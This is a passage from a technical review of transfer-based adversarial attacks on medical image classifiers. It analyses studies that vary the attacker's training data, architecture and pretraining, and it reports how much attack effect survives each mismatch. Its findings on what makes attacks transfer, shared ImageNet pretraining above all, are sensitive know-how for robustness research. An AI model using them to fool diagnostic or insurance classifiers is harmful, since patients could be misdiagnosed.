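An attacker's choice of training data affects two things at once: how well the surrogate matches the target, and how familiar the surrogate is with the images under attack. An experiment can separate them by taking two data groups and using each in all three roles. The surrogate, the target and the attacked images can each come from group 1 or group 2, which gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ cells. These success rates are invented:

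| Target's training data | Images attacked | Surrogate from group 1 | Surrogate from group 2 | Advantage of the surrogate that matches the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Group 1 | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 70% | 52% | 18 points |
| Group 2 | Group 2 | 36% | 58% | 22 points |
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 56% | 66% | 10 points |

In the first row, the attacked images come from the defender's scanners. The 60% is the matched baseline, and the 30% is the result for an attacker who has only the other group's data. In the second row, the attacked images come from a scanner that was not in the target's training data, as when a dermatologist photographs his own patients for an insurer's classifier. The 70% comes from a surrogate that was also trained without that scanner's images, and the 52% from a surrogate that was trained on them, and so on different data than the target.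 The last two rows repeat these two cases with the groups swapped.

Success rates are comparable only within a row, because a different target or different images may simply be easier to attack. Let $m$ be the benefit of matching the target's data, $f$ the benefit of knowing the attacked images, and $d$ any general superiority of group 1's surrogates, perhaps because its images are cleaner. If these effects add up, the four advantages are

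$$m+f+d=30, \quad m-f+d=18, \quad m+f-d=22, \quad m-f-d=10$$

The average of all four is $m = 20$, so $f = 6$ and $d = 4$. The first row alone would give an estimate of 30 points for the effect of the mismatch, but 4 of those points came from group 2's surrogates being worse in general. Because there are four equations for three unknowns, we can also check whether the effects are additive. They are not if the rows give different values of $f$.

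Each group must supply separate patients for the surrogate and the target. Otherwise the matched surrogate is trained on the target's patients, and $m$ again includes the sampling difference.

The cells are easy to confuse, as the deepfake experiments of Serrano and colleagues show. They describe two test cases as attacks in which attacker and defender have different datasets, and conclude from success rates of around 50% that an attacker does not need the defender's data distribution. But all their surrogates and targets were trained on the same collection, and only the attacked images came from another. This corresponds to the step from 60% in the table's first row to 70% in the second, where the surrogate matches the target in both rows, so it cannot show how an attacker with different training data would do. Their success rate also counts every misclassified image, and the detectors were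 already much worse on the second collection before any attack, with an average AUC of 0.798 compared with 0.954 on the first.

### The DUMB study

The framework that Serrano and colleagues borrowed comes from Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. The name stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, the three things an attacker may get wrong. Each can match the defender's or not, which gives eight cases:

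| Case | Image source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

These eight DUMB cases describe what differs between attacker and defender. They are separate from the eight cells above, which show which data group plays which role.

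The networks distinguished bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women, all non-medical tasks. For each task, Alecci and colleagues collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, about 14,000 images per set. They removed duplicates and unsuitable pictures, then kept 10,000 per set, half from each class. They used 3,500 images from each class for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

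The training sets had class balances of 50/50, 40/60, 30/70 or 20/80, and the networks used three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11). Combining three tasks, two sources, four balance levels and three architectures gave 72 networks. Within each task, each of the 24 networks served as the surrogate for seven standard attacks, which were tested against all 24 networks, including the surrogate itself. Six simple alterations that need no surrogate, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square, brought the total to 12,960 tests.

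Architecture mattered most, and much more than image source, at least for these older attacks. The attacks worked better in the four cases where the architectures matched, including the two with different image sources, and almost failed in the four where the architectures differed. The strongest attack was TI-FGSM, a version of FGSM designed to transfer, which succeeded nearly every time on men and women in four of the eight cases.

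Alecci and colleagues conclude that the data source has a real effect, but their statistical test compares two mismatches with each other, so it does not measure the loss from a mismatch. The test compares Bing surrogates against Google targets with the reverse, both with 20/80 balance. They report a significant difference for cats and dogs (p = 0.01), but they also write that the two curves for that task almost overlap and that the visible difference is in men and women, so one of the two statements may be a mistake. On men and women, the attacks on Google-trained targets did better, but those targets were also less accurate to begin with, which could explain the difference regardless of the surrogate's data.

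The comparison between cases also cannot separate the effect of changing the individual training images from the effect of changing the population. Surrogates with the same source as the target drew on the same pool of training images, so a change of source changed both. No surrogate used a separate pool of images from the same population. It is unclear how different the two populations were, since Bing and Google search much the same web.

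Class balance had a more distinct effect. When the target was trained on a 20/80 mix of men and women, attacks on images of the rarer class worked, but it was extremely hard to get an image of the common class classified as the rarer one. The log-odds argument predicts this, because a target trained on few examples of a class gives that class lower scores, so images of that class sit closer to the decision boundary. The result held for every surrogate balance, including 20/80, so it mostly reflects the target's own balance and not a mismatch. It suggests that for a medical classifier trained on few diseased patients, hiding a disease would be easier than faking one.

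The 20/80 networks also trained on fewer images, 4,375 instead of 7,000, because Alecci and colleagues created the imbalance by removing images of the rarer class. Some of the apparent effect of balance may therefore be due to the smaller training set.

*DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, used the same tasks with 240 networks and about 130,000 tests, mainly to evaluate defences. It describes telling men from women as the task most sensitive to a change of source. That task was also the hardest of the three in the original study, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) of 0.82 to 0.95 on unattacked images, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for telling bicycles from motorbikes. Many medical tasks are closer in difficulty to telling men from women.

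### How far apart two datasets are

The doubt about Bing and Google would be smaller if the study had measured the distance between the two sets of images. One way is to train a classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. If the datasets are equally large, the best possible accuracy is $\frac{1}{2}(1 + TV)$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Identical distributions therefore limit the classifier to 50%, and an accuracy of 75% means a distance of at least 0.5.

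Public chest X-ray collections are very easy to tell apart. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) took 100,000 images from each of four large collections, converted them to the same file format and size, cropped them to the lungs and covered the upper corners, where machine markings tend to appear. A ResNet-50 still identified the source collection with about 99% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy was 89% when it was given only the outlines of the organs. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also finds strong signatures of the source in these four collections, and links them to the loss of accuracy when a diagnostic model trained on one collection is used on another.

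A score of 99% has a drawback as a distance, because it leaves no room to rank one pair of hospitals as farther apart than another. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) has no such ceiling at perfect separation. An encoder, which is a network that summarizes an image as a short list of numbers, first turns the images of one dataset into $z_1, \dots, z_m$ and those of the other into $z'_1, \dots, z'_n$. A kernel $k$ then scores the similarity of any two summaries, from 1 for identical ones down towards 0. *Automatic dataset shift identification* gives the estimate as

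$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(z_i, z_j)}{m(m-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} k(z'_i, z'_j)}{n(n-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z'_j)}{mn}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each dataset, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the datasets have the same distribution, the result is close to zero. To judge whether a value is larger than expected by chance, researchers pool the images, randomly split them into two groups many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as large.

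Whether a test detects a shift between datasets depends on which image features the encoder captures. On mammograms from different scanners, tests that compared image features detected at least 80% of the shifts with 250 examinations, except when the encoder had random weights. A test that used only the diagnostic model's outputs detected 25%.

Neither distance alone predicts how well an attack transfers. Two datasets may differ in a texture that no diagnosis depends on, which makes them easy to tell apart but does little to weaken an attack. Both methods also compare only images, so they give a distance of zero when two teams label the same images by different rules.

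Comparing the features that networks have learned comes closer to explaining why attacks transfer. In *Towards Predicting the Success of Transfer-based Attacks by Quantifying Shared Feature Representations*, Dale, Qiu and colleagues (2024) compared the features that pairs of networks extract from the same images and found a correlation of 0.56 between feature similarity and successful transfer. However, all their networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so the differences came from the architectures. The measure has yet to be tested on differences in training data.

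### Scoring the attack

The attack success rate counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. Because different targets may classify different images correctly, Wang and colleagues use only images that every system classifies correctly in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. This makes the comparison fair, but it favours easy images, which tend to have larger margins, so the rates may understate how often attacks would succeed across the full range of patients.

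The AUC after the attack uses all the images and does not depend on a threshold. To compare experiments whose classifiers start from different AUCs, it helps to express the damage from a mismatched attack as a share of the damage from a matched one:

$$\text{retained effect} = \frac{\text{clean AUC} - \text{AUC under mismatched attack}}{\text{clean AUC} - \text{AUC under matched attack}}$$

This ratio is a convenient summary, not a standard metric. The most similar published metric is the normalized success rate of Wang and colleagues, which divides the success of a transfer attack by that of a white-box attack on the same target. Their metric also reflects any success lost to differences in architecture and random seed, whereas the retained effect excludes those losses if both surrogates are built the same way.

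A retained effect can be interpreted only if it is clear which surrogate counts as "matched". In a hypothetical example, a target has a clean AUC of 0.90, and attacks reduce it to 0.30 through a same-patient surrogate, 0.42 through a same-population surrogate and 0.54 through an other-population surrogate. The losses are 0.60, 0.48 and 0.36. Changing the patients retains 80% of the effect (0.48/0.60), and then changing the population retains 75% of the 0.48 loss (0.36/0.48). Comparing the other-population surrogate directly with the same-patient surrogate gives 60% (0.36/0.60), which overstates the protection from a different population because it includes the effect of changing the patients.

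The ratio becomes unstable when the matched attack does little damage, because a small denominator magnifies chance variation. Marchiori and colleagues had this problem with a similar ratio, the share of an attack's success that a defence removes. About 73% of cases where a defence appeared to backfire used the weakest of their five attack strengths. The ratio is also misleading when the perturbation is so large that both attacks push the AUC close to 0. The retained effect then approaches 100%, even though the mismatched attacker may have needed a much larger change to get there. Results at several perturbation sizes reveal both problems.

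### Subtracting the effect of noise

A perturbation can change the classifier's prediction for some images just by degrading them, regardless of its pattern. For tasks with many classes, Wang and colleagues check for this by requiring the attack to produce one chosen wrong answer, which degradation alone rarely does. This check doesn't work for a classifier with two diagnoses, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

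In either case, the researcher can control for noise by randomly shuffling the pixels of the finished perturbation and adding the result to the image. The shuffled version has the same changes in brightness, but they no longer line up with the surrogate's gradient. Any images whose classification it changes give an estimate of the damage from noise alone.

Here is an example with invented counts. A target correctly classifies 160 lung nodules, small spots on a CT scan that may or may not be cancer. An attack through a matched surrogate flips 96 of them (60%), an attack through a mismatched surrogate flips 56 (35%), and shuffled noise flips 8 (5%). Success rates can take the place of AUC losses in the retained effect:

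$$\frac{56}{96} \approx 58\% \qquad\qquad \frac{56-8}{96-8} = \frac{48}{88} \approx 55\%$$

The mismatched attacker keeps about 58% of the effect without the correction and about 55% with it. The correction is small because the noise flipped few nodules. If the noise had flipped 40, the corrected figure would have been 16/56, or 29%, and most of the mismatched attack's apparent success would have come from simple image degradation.

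Even with 160 nodules, the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected ratio is wide, from about 46% to 75% if the two counts are treated as independent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends comparing attacks image by image instead of only comparing averages, which would narrow the interval if both surrogates tend to flip the same nodules.

The DUMB study suggests how much this kind of control can matter. Its simple alterations, which use no surrogate, outperformed the gradient-based attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task. This happened mostly where the architectures differed and the transferred attacks were weak.

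### Visibility, and what the 2026 medical study adds

An attack on a hospital also has to escape notice. The perturbation size limits each pixel but says little about how the whole image looks, so many studies add the structural similarity index (SSIM). For a small window of the original image $x$ and the altered image $x'$, it is

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + c_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + c_2)}$$

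Here $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two windows, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score averaged over all windows is 1 for identical images and falls as brightness, contrast or pattern diverge. Alecci and colleagues allowed any attack with an average SSIM of at least 0.4, and tried perturbations of up to 0.3, or about 77/255. Curl and colleagues call 32/255 clearly visible, so a radiologist would probably notice some of the DUMB attacks.

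The April 2026 study by Curl and colleagues is the largest attempt to relate the visibility of a perturbation to its transfer in medical images. It covers tissue slides, skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays, with seven networks, seven attacks and five perturbation sizes, for a total of 3,500 combinations. The success rate was almost uncorrelated with SSIM (−0.11) and with the total size of the change (0.03). Transfer between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% as the perturbation limit rose from 2/255 to 32/255.

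Curl and colleagues take the flat curve as evidence that success and visibility are separate properties, and they recommend reporting both. The recommendation is sound, but the curve more likely results from a fault in the measurement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists checking that the success rate rises with perturbation size as a basic test of an evaluation. The networks had not been trained on the medical tasks, and the success rate counted every misclassified image. A network that guesses among the nine tissue types is wrong 89% of the time without any attack, and one that guesses among five retinal grades is wrong 80% of the time. Such errors would keep the success rate high and flat whatever the attacker did.

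The study's best transfer result needs similar caution. Single-surrogate attacks succeeded 80.5% to 81.4% of the time, and an ensemble attack succeeded 92.3% of the time. But the ensemble combined the gradients of all the networks in a family, which would include the target, so it was probably not a black-box attack. Curl and colleagues also did not vary the training data, since every network had the same ImageNet pretraining. The study's main contribution to research on mismatched data is that it reports visibility alongside success. It also illustrates well why clean accuracy must be reported with them.

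### Errors that imitate a mismatch

Attacks made with a mismatched surrogate may fail because the surrogate is a bad classifier rather than because of the mismatch. If the second hospital's images are blurry or carelessly labeled, its surrogate's gradients will be poor for attacking any classifier, including one trained at the same hospital. Researchers can check for this by reporting each surrogate's accuracy on new patients from its own population and the success of white-box attacks on it. Poor accuracy on the defender's patients doesn't show that the surrogate is a bad classifier, because the mismatch itself may cause it.

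Training sets of unequal size cause the same confusion. If the defender's hospital supplies 20,000 images and the other hospital 2,000, a surrogate trained on the other hospital's images differs in both population and amount of training data, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Richards and colleagues avoided this by halving every training set, and Bortsova and colleagues also compared development sets of equal size. The drawback is that all the networks learn from less data than a real developer would use.

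Patient leakage has the opposite effect, making the sampling difference look smaller than it is. Many patients have several X-rays. If a researcher randomly splits the images in half, instead of splitting the patients, a person with three images has a 75% chance of appearing on both sides. Some of the supposedly new patients are then also in the target's training data. Dack and Dai suggest that leakage between training and validation sets may explain why many COVID-19 classifiers reported over 99% accuracy but proved unusable in clinics. To avoid leakage, they split their own data by patient.

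The last common error is to train each network only once. Networks trained on the same data with different random seeds are not equally vulnerable, and testing more images does not help because every image goes through the same pair of networks. Suppose the success rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each reduces that standard deviation to about 3 points. Richards and colleagues ran every combination five times and found that the results varied most when the surrogate and target had few classes in common. One pass through their 25 combinations on CIFAR-100 took 62.5 hours of training on a graphics processor, and all five took 312.5 hours.

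## Different patients from the same population

Bortsova and colleagues trained the attacker's and defender's models on different patients. In every earlier study of black-box attacks on medical classifiers that they knew of, both sides had used the same training data. The closest precedent was a 2013 experiment on handwritten digits, in which Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST dataset into two halves of 30,000 images and trained simple networks on each. Adversarial examples computed on a network trained on one half were substantially less effective against networks trained on the other, and even less effective when the architectures also differed.

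### The patient split

The medical experiment used three public datasets: retinal photographs from a Kaggle competition, chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, and small image patches from PatchCamelyon, cut from scanned slides of lymph node tissue.

| | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Diabetic eye disease of grade 2 or worse | 14 findings, plus "no finding" | Spread of breast cancer |
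| Images in first half (d1) | 39,030 | 43,657 | 147,456 |
| Images in second half (d2) | 39,028 | 42,867 | 147,456 |
| Test images | 10,644 | 25,596 | 32,768 |

Bortsova and colleagues set aside the test images and randomly divided the remaining patients into two halves, d1 and d2. The target always trained on d1. One surrogate also trained on d1, a second on d2, and a third on a random half of d2. They trained targets and surrogates using two standard convolutional networks, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and attacked each target through surrogates of both architectures. When a surrogate trained on d1 had the same architecture as the target, the two differed only in their random starting weights.

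Because the split was random, the comparison between d1 and d2 measures a sampling difference and none of the three shifts.

The tissue split may have been by patch rather than by patient. Patients contribute different numbers of patches, so splitting by patient would be unlikely to produce two halves of exactly 147,456 patches. If the split was by patch, some patients are in both halves, and the tissue result understates the effect of new patients.

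The attacker could not query the target and used FGSM or 20 steps of PGD. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, and the perturbation size was 0.02, which is 1% of the range, or about 2.5/255 in the units most other studies use. Bortsova and colleagues tried six sizes from 0.01 to 0.06 and chose the largest that still looked subtle in all three kinds of image. The first authors judged this by eye, without testing it on doctors, and found the change already visible in X-rays. The average SSIM was at least 0.92.

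Shuffled noise of this size lowered the average AUC by no more than 0.01, so almost all the damage came from the pattern of the perturbation. The pattern accounted for a smaller share of the damage when perturbations were larger. At 0.06, shuffled FGSM noise reduced the retinal AUC from 0.86 to 0.73, about a quarter of the drop caused by the unshuffled attack.

### How much of the attack survived

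The table below gives the target's AUC, averaged over both attacks and both networks. The percentages are the retained effect relative to the same-patient surrogate with the same choice of architecture.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's patients | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target | Different | 0.56 (71%) | 0.56 (70%) | 0.67 (43%) |
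| Same as target | Different, half as many images | 0.75 (26%) | 0.59 (59%) | 0.65 (48%) |
| Different | Same | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Different | 0.66 (65%) | 0.65 (91%) | 0.74 (81%) |
| Different | Different, half as many images | 0.80 (19%) | 0.69 (55%) | 0.71 (100%) |

With the same architecture but data from different patients, an attacker kept about 70% of the attack's effect on retinal photographs and X-rays, and 43% on tissue images. The paper's discussion gives the rise in AUC as 30–40% for retina and tissue, but these figures give 27% and 63%. A 30% loss of effect gives the defender little protection, since the X-ray classifier's AUC under attack is still only 0.56, barely better than guessing, even though the attacker had no data from its training patients.

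PGD lost more of its effect than FGSM in all three collections. Based on the separate results in the paper's supplement, FGSM retained 74% of its effect on retina images, 70% on X-rays and 47% on tissue images, while PGD retained 69%, 63% and 39%. The gaps are small but consistent with PGD overfitting to its surrogate model.

It is unclear why tissue was affected most. One possible explanation is that many patches come from the same slide and share its staining, so a set of 147,456 patches contains far fewer independent examples. Each network could then learn many features specific to its own patients. This explanation works only if the data were really split by patient.

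### The retinal result depends on one network

The averages hide a large disagreement between the two architectures. Bortsova and colleagues list each network's results in the supplement, and the retained effect can be worked out separately for each:

| Target and surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Inception-v3 | 50% | 66% | 52% |
| Both DenseNet-121 | 103% | 69% | 36% |

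For DenseNet-121 on retinal photographs, training the surrogate on different patients did not weaken the attacks. FGSM reduced the AUC from 0.84 to 0.45 with either surrogate, and PGD reduced it to 0.53 with the same patients and 0.51 with different ones. The paper's main text nevertheless describes the weakening as holding for both architectures and both attacks.

The pattern depends on the surrogate's architecture rather than the target's. The Inception-v3 surrogate trained on d2 was also poor at attacking the DenseNet-121 target, leaving it with an AUC of 0.66 under FGSM and 0.78 under PGD, compared with 0.50 and 0.59 for the surrogate trained on d1. The DenseNet-121 surrogate attacked the Inception-v3 target almost as well when trained on d2 as when trained on d1.

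This could mean that Inception-v3 learns more from the peculiarities of its training sample. There was only one surrogate per architecture and training set, so a single bad training run could also explain the result. The tables don't give the d2 surrogates' accuracy on unaltered images, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

The X-ray and tissue results are more consistent. Attacks from the surrogate trained on different patients did less damage in all eight comparisons with the same architecture (two collections, two networks, two attacks). Using a different sample of patients therefore probably weakens attacks between networks that start from random weights. The exact percentages are much less certain, especially the 71% for retina, which averages one network where the attack lost half its effect and another where it lost none.

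### Fewer images, or another architecture

For retinal photographs, the amount of training data affected the attack more than which patients the data came from. Training the surrogate on different patients raised the AUC under attack from 0.44 to 0.56, and then halving the number of images raised it to 0.75. The difference was clearest with DenseNet-121. The attack was no weaker when the patients changed, but it lost most of its effect when the surrogate was trained on only 19,514 photographs, probably because that surrogate had learned the disease less well.

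This seems to conflict with the handwritten-digit experiments of Demontis and colleagues, in which attacks built on simple surrogates transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on a fifth of the data. But telling eights from nines takes far fewer examples than learning the signs of diabetic eye disease from scratch.

Halving the data had a smaller effect on X-rays, where the AUC under attack rose from 0.56 to 0.59. On tissue the attack seemed to get slightly stronger, but part of that result may be an error, because the supplement gives identical figures for the Inception-v3 surrogates trained on d2 and on half of d2, for both attacks and both targets. Attacks from the DenseNet-121 surrogates did get slightly stronger with less data. Against a DenseNet-121 target, for example, the AUC fell from about 0.70 to 0.65. The smaller set still had 73,728 patches, which may have been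 enough to learn the task, and the remaining difference could be chance.

A different architecture did more to protect X-ray and tissue classifiers than different patients did, while for retinal photographs the two effects were about equal. When both differed, the protections added up only for the retina:

| Rise in AUC under attack compared with the fully matched surrogate | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
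|---|---|---|---|
| Different patients only | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Different architecture only | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

For X-rays, training on different patients added only 0.01 when the architectures already differed, probably because both changes weaken largely the same part of an attack. Part of an attack exploits patterns that any network learns from X-rays, and part exploits details specific to one architecture trained on one sample. Changing the architecture already removes most of the second part, so changing the patients has little further effect.

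The 91% retained effect for X-rays in this setting should be read with caution because it compares two small losses, 0.10 and 0.11.

### Pretraining on ImageNet

All the networks so far started from random weights, but most medical classifiers are pretrained on ImageNet. Bortsova and colleagues tested the effect of this pretraining in a separate experiment, training every target and surrogate on d1. Each cell of the table gives two AUCs under attack, first for a surrogate with the target's architecture and then for a surrogate with the other architecture.

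| Target starts from | Surrogate starts from | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.31 / 0.50 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| Random weights | Random weights | 0.44 / 0.55 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.41 / 0.71 |
| Random weights | ImageNet | 0.63 / 0.71 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.60 / 0.69 |
| ImageNet | Random weights | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.75 |

When both retinal networks were pretrained, the attack completely reversed the target's ranking of images, lowering its AUC from 0.94 to 0.00. Even when their architectures differed, attacks from a pretrained surrogate lowered a pretrained target's AUC to 0.24, doing more damage than attacks between fully matched networks that were randomly initialized.

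This happened because both networks had been through the same pretraining, not because pretrained retinal classifiers are fragile against any attack. A surrogate that started from random weights only reduced the pretrained classifiers' AUC from 0.94 to 0.80. An attacker can easily use the same pretraining, since ImageNet weights are freely available.

Bortsova and colleagues suggest two reasons why pretraining improves transfer. Pretrained networks with the same architecture begin with identical weights and need less training to reach a good result, so their weights may end up similar. They may also keep some of the features they learned from everyday photographs, and networks that rely on the same features will have similar gradients. The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because pretraining also improved transfer between networks with different architectures, which don't share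 starting weights, for both retina and X-ray images.

The second reason fits the differences between collections. Pretraining raised the clean AUC by 0.08 for retinal photographs and 0.03 for X-rays, and it also strengthened transfer more for retinal photographs than for X-rays. A network that benefits more from ImageNet features presumably keeps more of them. With only three collections, though, this correlation is weak evidence.

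For tissue, pretraining did not improve the clean AUC. Patches of stained cells look little like everyday photographs, and the tissue collection is large enough to learn from directly, so these networks may have replaced most of what they had learned from ImageNet. That would explain why pretraining had no effect on transfer, but it actually made attacks transfer less well, the reverse of its effect for the other collections. When the attacker's and defender's networks had the same architecture, the defender's AUC under attack was 0.61 if both were pretrained and 0.41 if both were randomly initialized. This reversal has no good explanation yet, but a single bad run is an unlikely cause because it appeared in both Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 and under both attacks.

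Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, studied shared pretraining on a much larger scale, though without medical images. They adapted 21 publicly available pretrained networks to four collections of photographs, including pets and flowers, to produce 352 classifiers. They attacked each classifier with adversarial images made using other classifiers built from the same pretrained network, testing about 20,000 pairs.

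The most important unknown for the attacker was whether the developer had retrained the whole network or only added new final layers. The choice of training data came second. Transfer attacks did almost as much damage as white-box attacks when the developer had trained only the final layers, but were much weaker when every weight had been retrained.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack that needs only the pretrained network, without labels or a surrogate trained on the task. It changes the image until the network's internal representation of it points in a different direction from the original. In a test with one pretrained ResNet-50, this attack worked about as well as, or better than, one using a surrogate built with the target's own data and settings. If the same is true of medical classifiers, keeping patient data private would not help much when the pretrained weights are public.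 *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* likewise attributes a weakness in medical classifiers to transfer learning from everyday photographs.

### Small targets with private data

Bortsova and colleagues did not repeat the main patient split with pretrained networks, so there is no figure for the retained effect on the kind of classifier that hospitals are most likely to use. Their closest experiment represents a developer with a small private collection facing an attacker with a large public one. They trained the targets on a tenth of d1 (3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 tissue patches) and the surrogates on all of d2.

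| Target and surrogate | Condition | Retina | Chest X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained | No attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Both pretrained | Same architecture | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Both pretrained | Different architecture | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Both from random weights | No attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Both from random weights | Same architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
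| Both from random weights | Different architecture | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The pretrained retinal target shared no patients with the attacker, yet its AUC still fell from 0.88 to 0.13. When both networks were DenseNet-121s, PGD lowered it to 0.01. At least for retinal photographs, shared pretraining can therefore outweigh the protection that different patients provide. The amount of protection lost cannot be calculated because no surrogate was trained on the target's own 3,906 photographs for comparison.

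PGD also did better than FGSM here whenever the two retinal networks had the same architecture, whereas FGSM had done better between the randomly initialized networks in the main experiment. PGD fits the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, which is less of a drawback if the target relies on the same features.

The randomly initialized targets look almost immune, but the retinal one was a poor classifier even before the attack. Its AUC was 0.61, which is not far above guessing and too low for clinical use. It had probably learned few of the features that the surrogate's attack exploits. The X-ray target was not much better, with an AUC of 0.64.

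Tissue is the only case where the small target's robustness may be meaningful. That target had a respectable clean AUC of 0.81 and lost only 0.03 when attacked using a surrogate of the same architecture. The full-sized target, attacked with the same method using a surrogate trained on the same d2 patients, fell from 0.87 to 0.67. Training on a tenth of the data lowered clean AUC by 0.06 but resulted in a higher AUC under attack. Bortsova and colleagues conclude that different data gives more protection when the target's training set is small. Among the randomly initialized networks, the tissue result is the only good evidence for this, and it comes from one target per architecture.

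### Replications and related experiments

No one seems to have directly replicated the patient-split experiment in medical imaging. In *Unveiling Hidden Variables in Adversarial Attack Transferability on Pre-Trained Models*, Akhtom, Singh and Chew (2024) cite the earlier result and vary the training data, but they study a different question.

Akhtom and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 surrogate to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and used it to attack two EfficientNet-B0 targets. One target was trained on the same COVID-19 collection and the other on X-rays of pneumonia. The second target labelled every attacked COVID-19 image as normal, even at the smallest perturbation. The researchers interpret this as a serious vulnerability, but that target had learned to recognize a different disease and might have missed most COVID-19 cases even without an attack. The tables of attack results start at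 a perturbation of 0.01, so they don't show how many it would have missed without one.

Studies using everyday photographs also usually give the attacker and defender the same training data. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, list the experiments behind 18 well-known attacks and find overlapping training data in nearly all of them. To test an attacker without that advantage, they downloaded about two million images from sources such as Flickr and Google, trained surrogates on a cleaned subset, and used these to attack networks trained on ImageNet. They also attacked the same networks using surrogates trained on ImageNet.

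| Surrogates used together | Drop in accuracy, separate data | Drop in accuracy, shared data |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, ResNet-18 | 53.9 points | 57.8 points |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 57.1 points | 67.5 points |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 58.1 points | 71.9 points |

Attacks using surrogates trained on separate data kept 81% to 93% of the effect. This modest loss may come from the number of classes rather than the images, since these surrogates distinguished about 25 classes and those trained on ImageNet distinguished 1,000. With the first set of surrogates and separate data, the drop in accuracy grew from 33.6 points with two classes to 53.9 with about 25. The downloaded photographs may also differ from ImageNet's in ways that a random split would not produce. The comparison still suggests that separately collected data is a weak defence against an attacker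 who combines several surrogates, an approach Bortsova and colleagues did not try.

The overlap experiments by Richards and colleagues are closer to the medical design. The effect of overlap also varied between cases. On CIFAR-10, the attack worked better when the attacker and defender shared no training images than when they shared all of them, and the researchers could not explain this reversal. The DenseNet-121 result for retinal photographs is therefore not the only case in which using different training images failed to weaken an attack.

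Richards and colleagues also trained both the attacker's and the defender's models on adversarial examples, to see whether this standard defence works better when the attacker's images are different. The defence's benefit was almost unrelated to the share of images the two sides had in common (a correlation of 0.01). The researchers suggest estimating the risk to a particular system by running their class-hiding attack from a surrogate that shares none of the target's images and few of its classes. This gives a lower bound on the attacker's success without a separate experiment for every degree of overlap.

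## Different hospitals, devices and labelling practices in X-ray, retinal and tissue images

Bortsova and colleagues split patients at random, so the attacker's and defender's data came from the same machines and laboratories and followed the same labelling rules. An attacker who downloads another hospital's public collection usually has data that differs in these respects. Many studies have measured how such differences affect a classifier's ordinary accuracy, but very few have measured their effect on transferred attacks.

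### What changes between hospitals

A chest X-ray's appearance depends on the detector and on the manufacturer's software, which adjusts contrast and sharpens edges before anyone sees the image. In a radiology room, the patient usually stands and the beam enters through the back. For patients too ill to leave their beds, staff use portable machines, and the beam usually enters through the chest, which makes the heart look larger. X-rays from a hospital with a big intensive care unit therefore look different, in addition to showing sicker patients.

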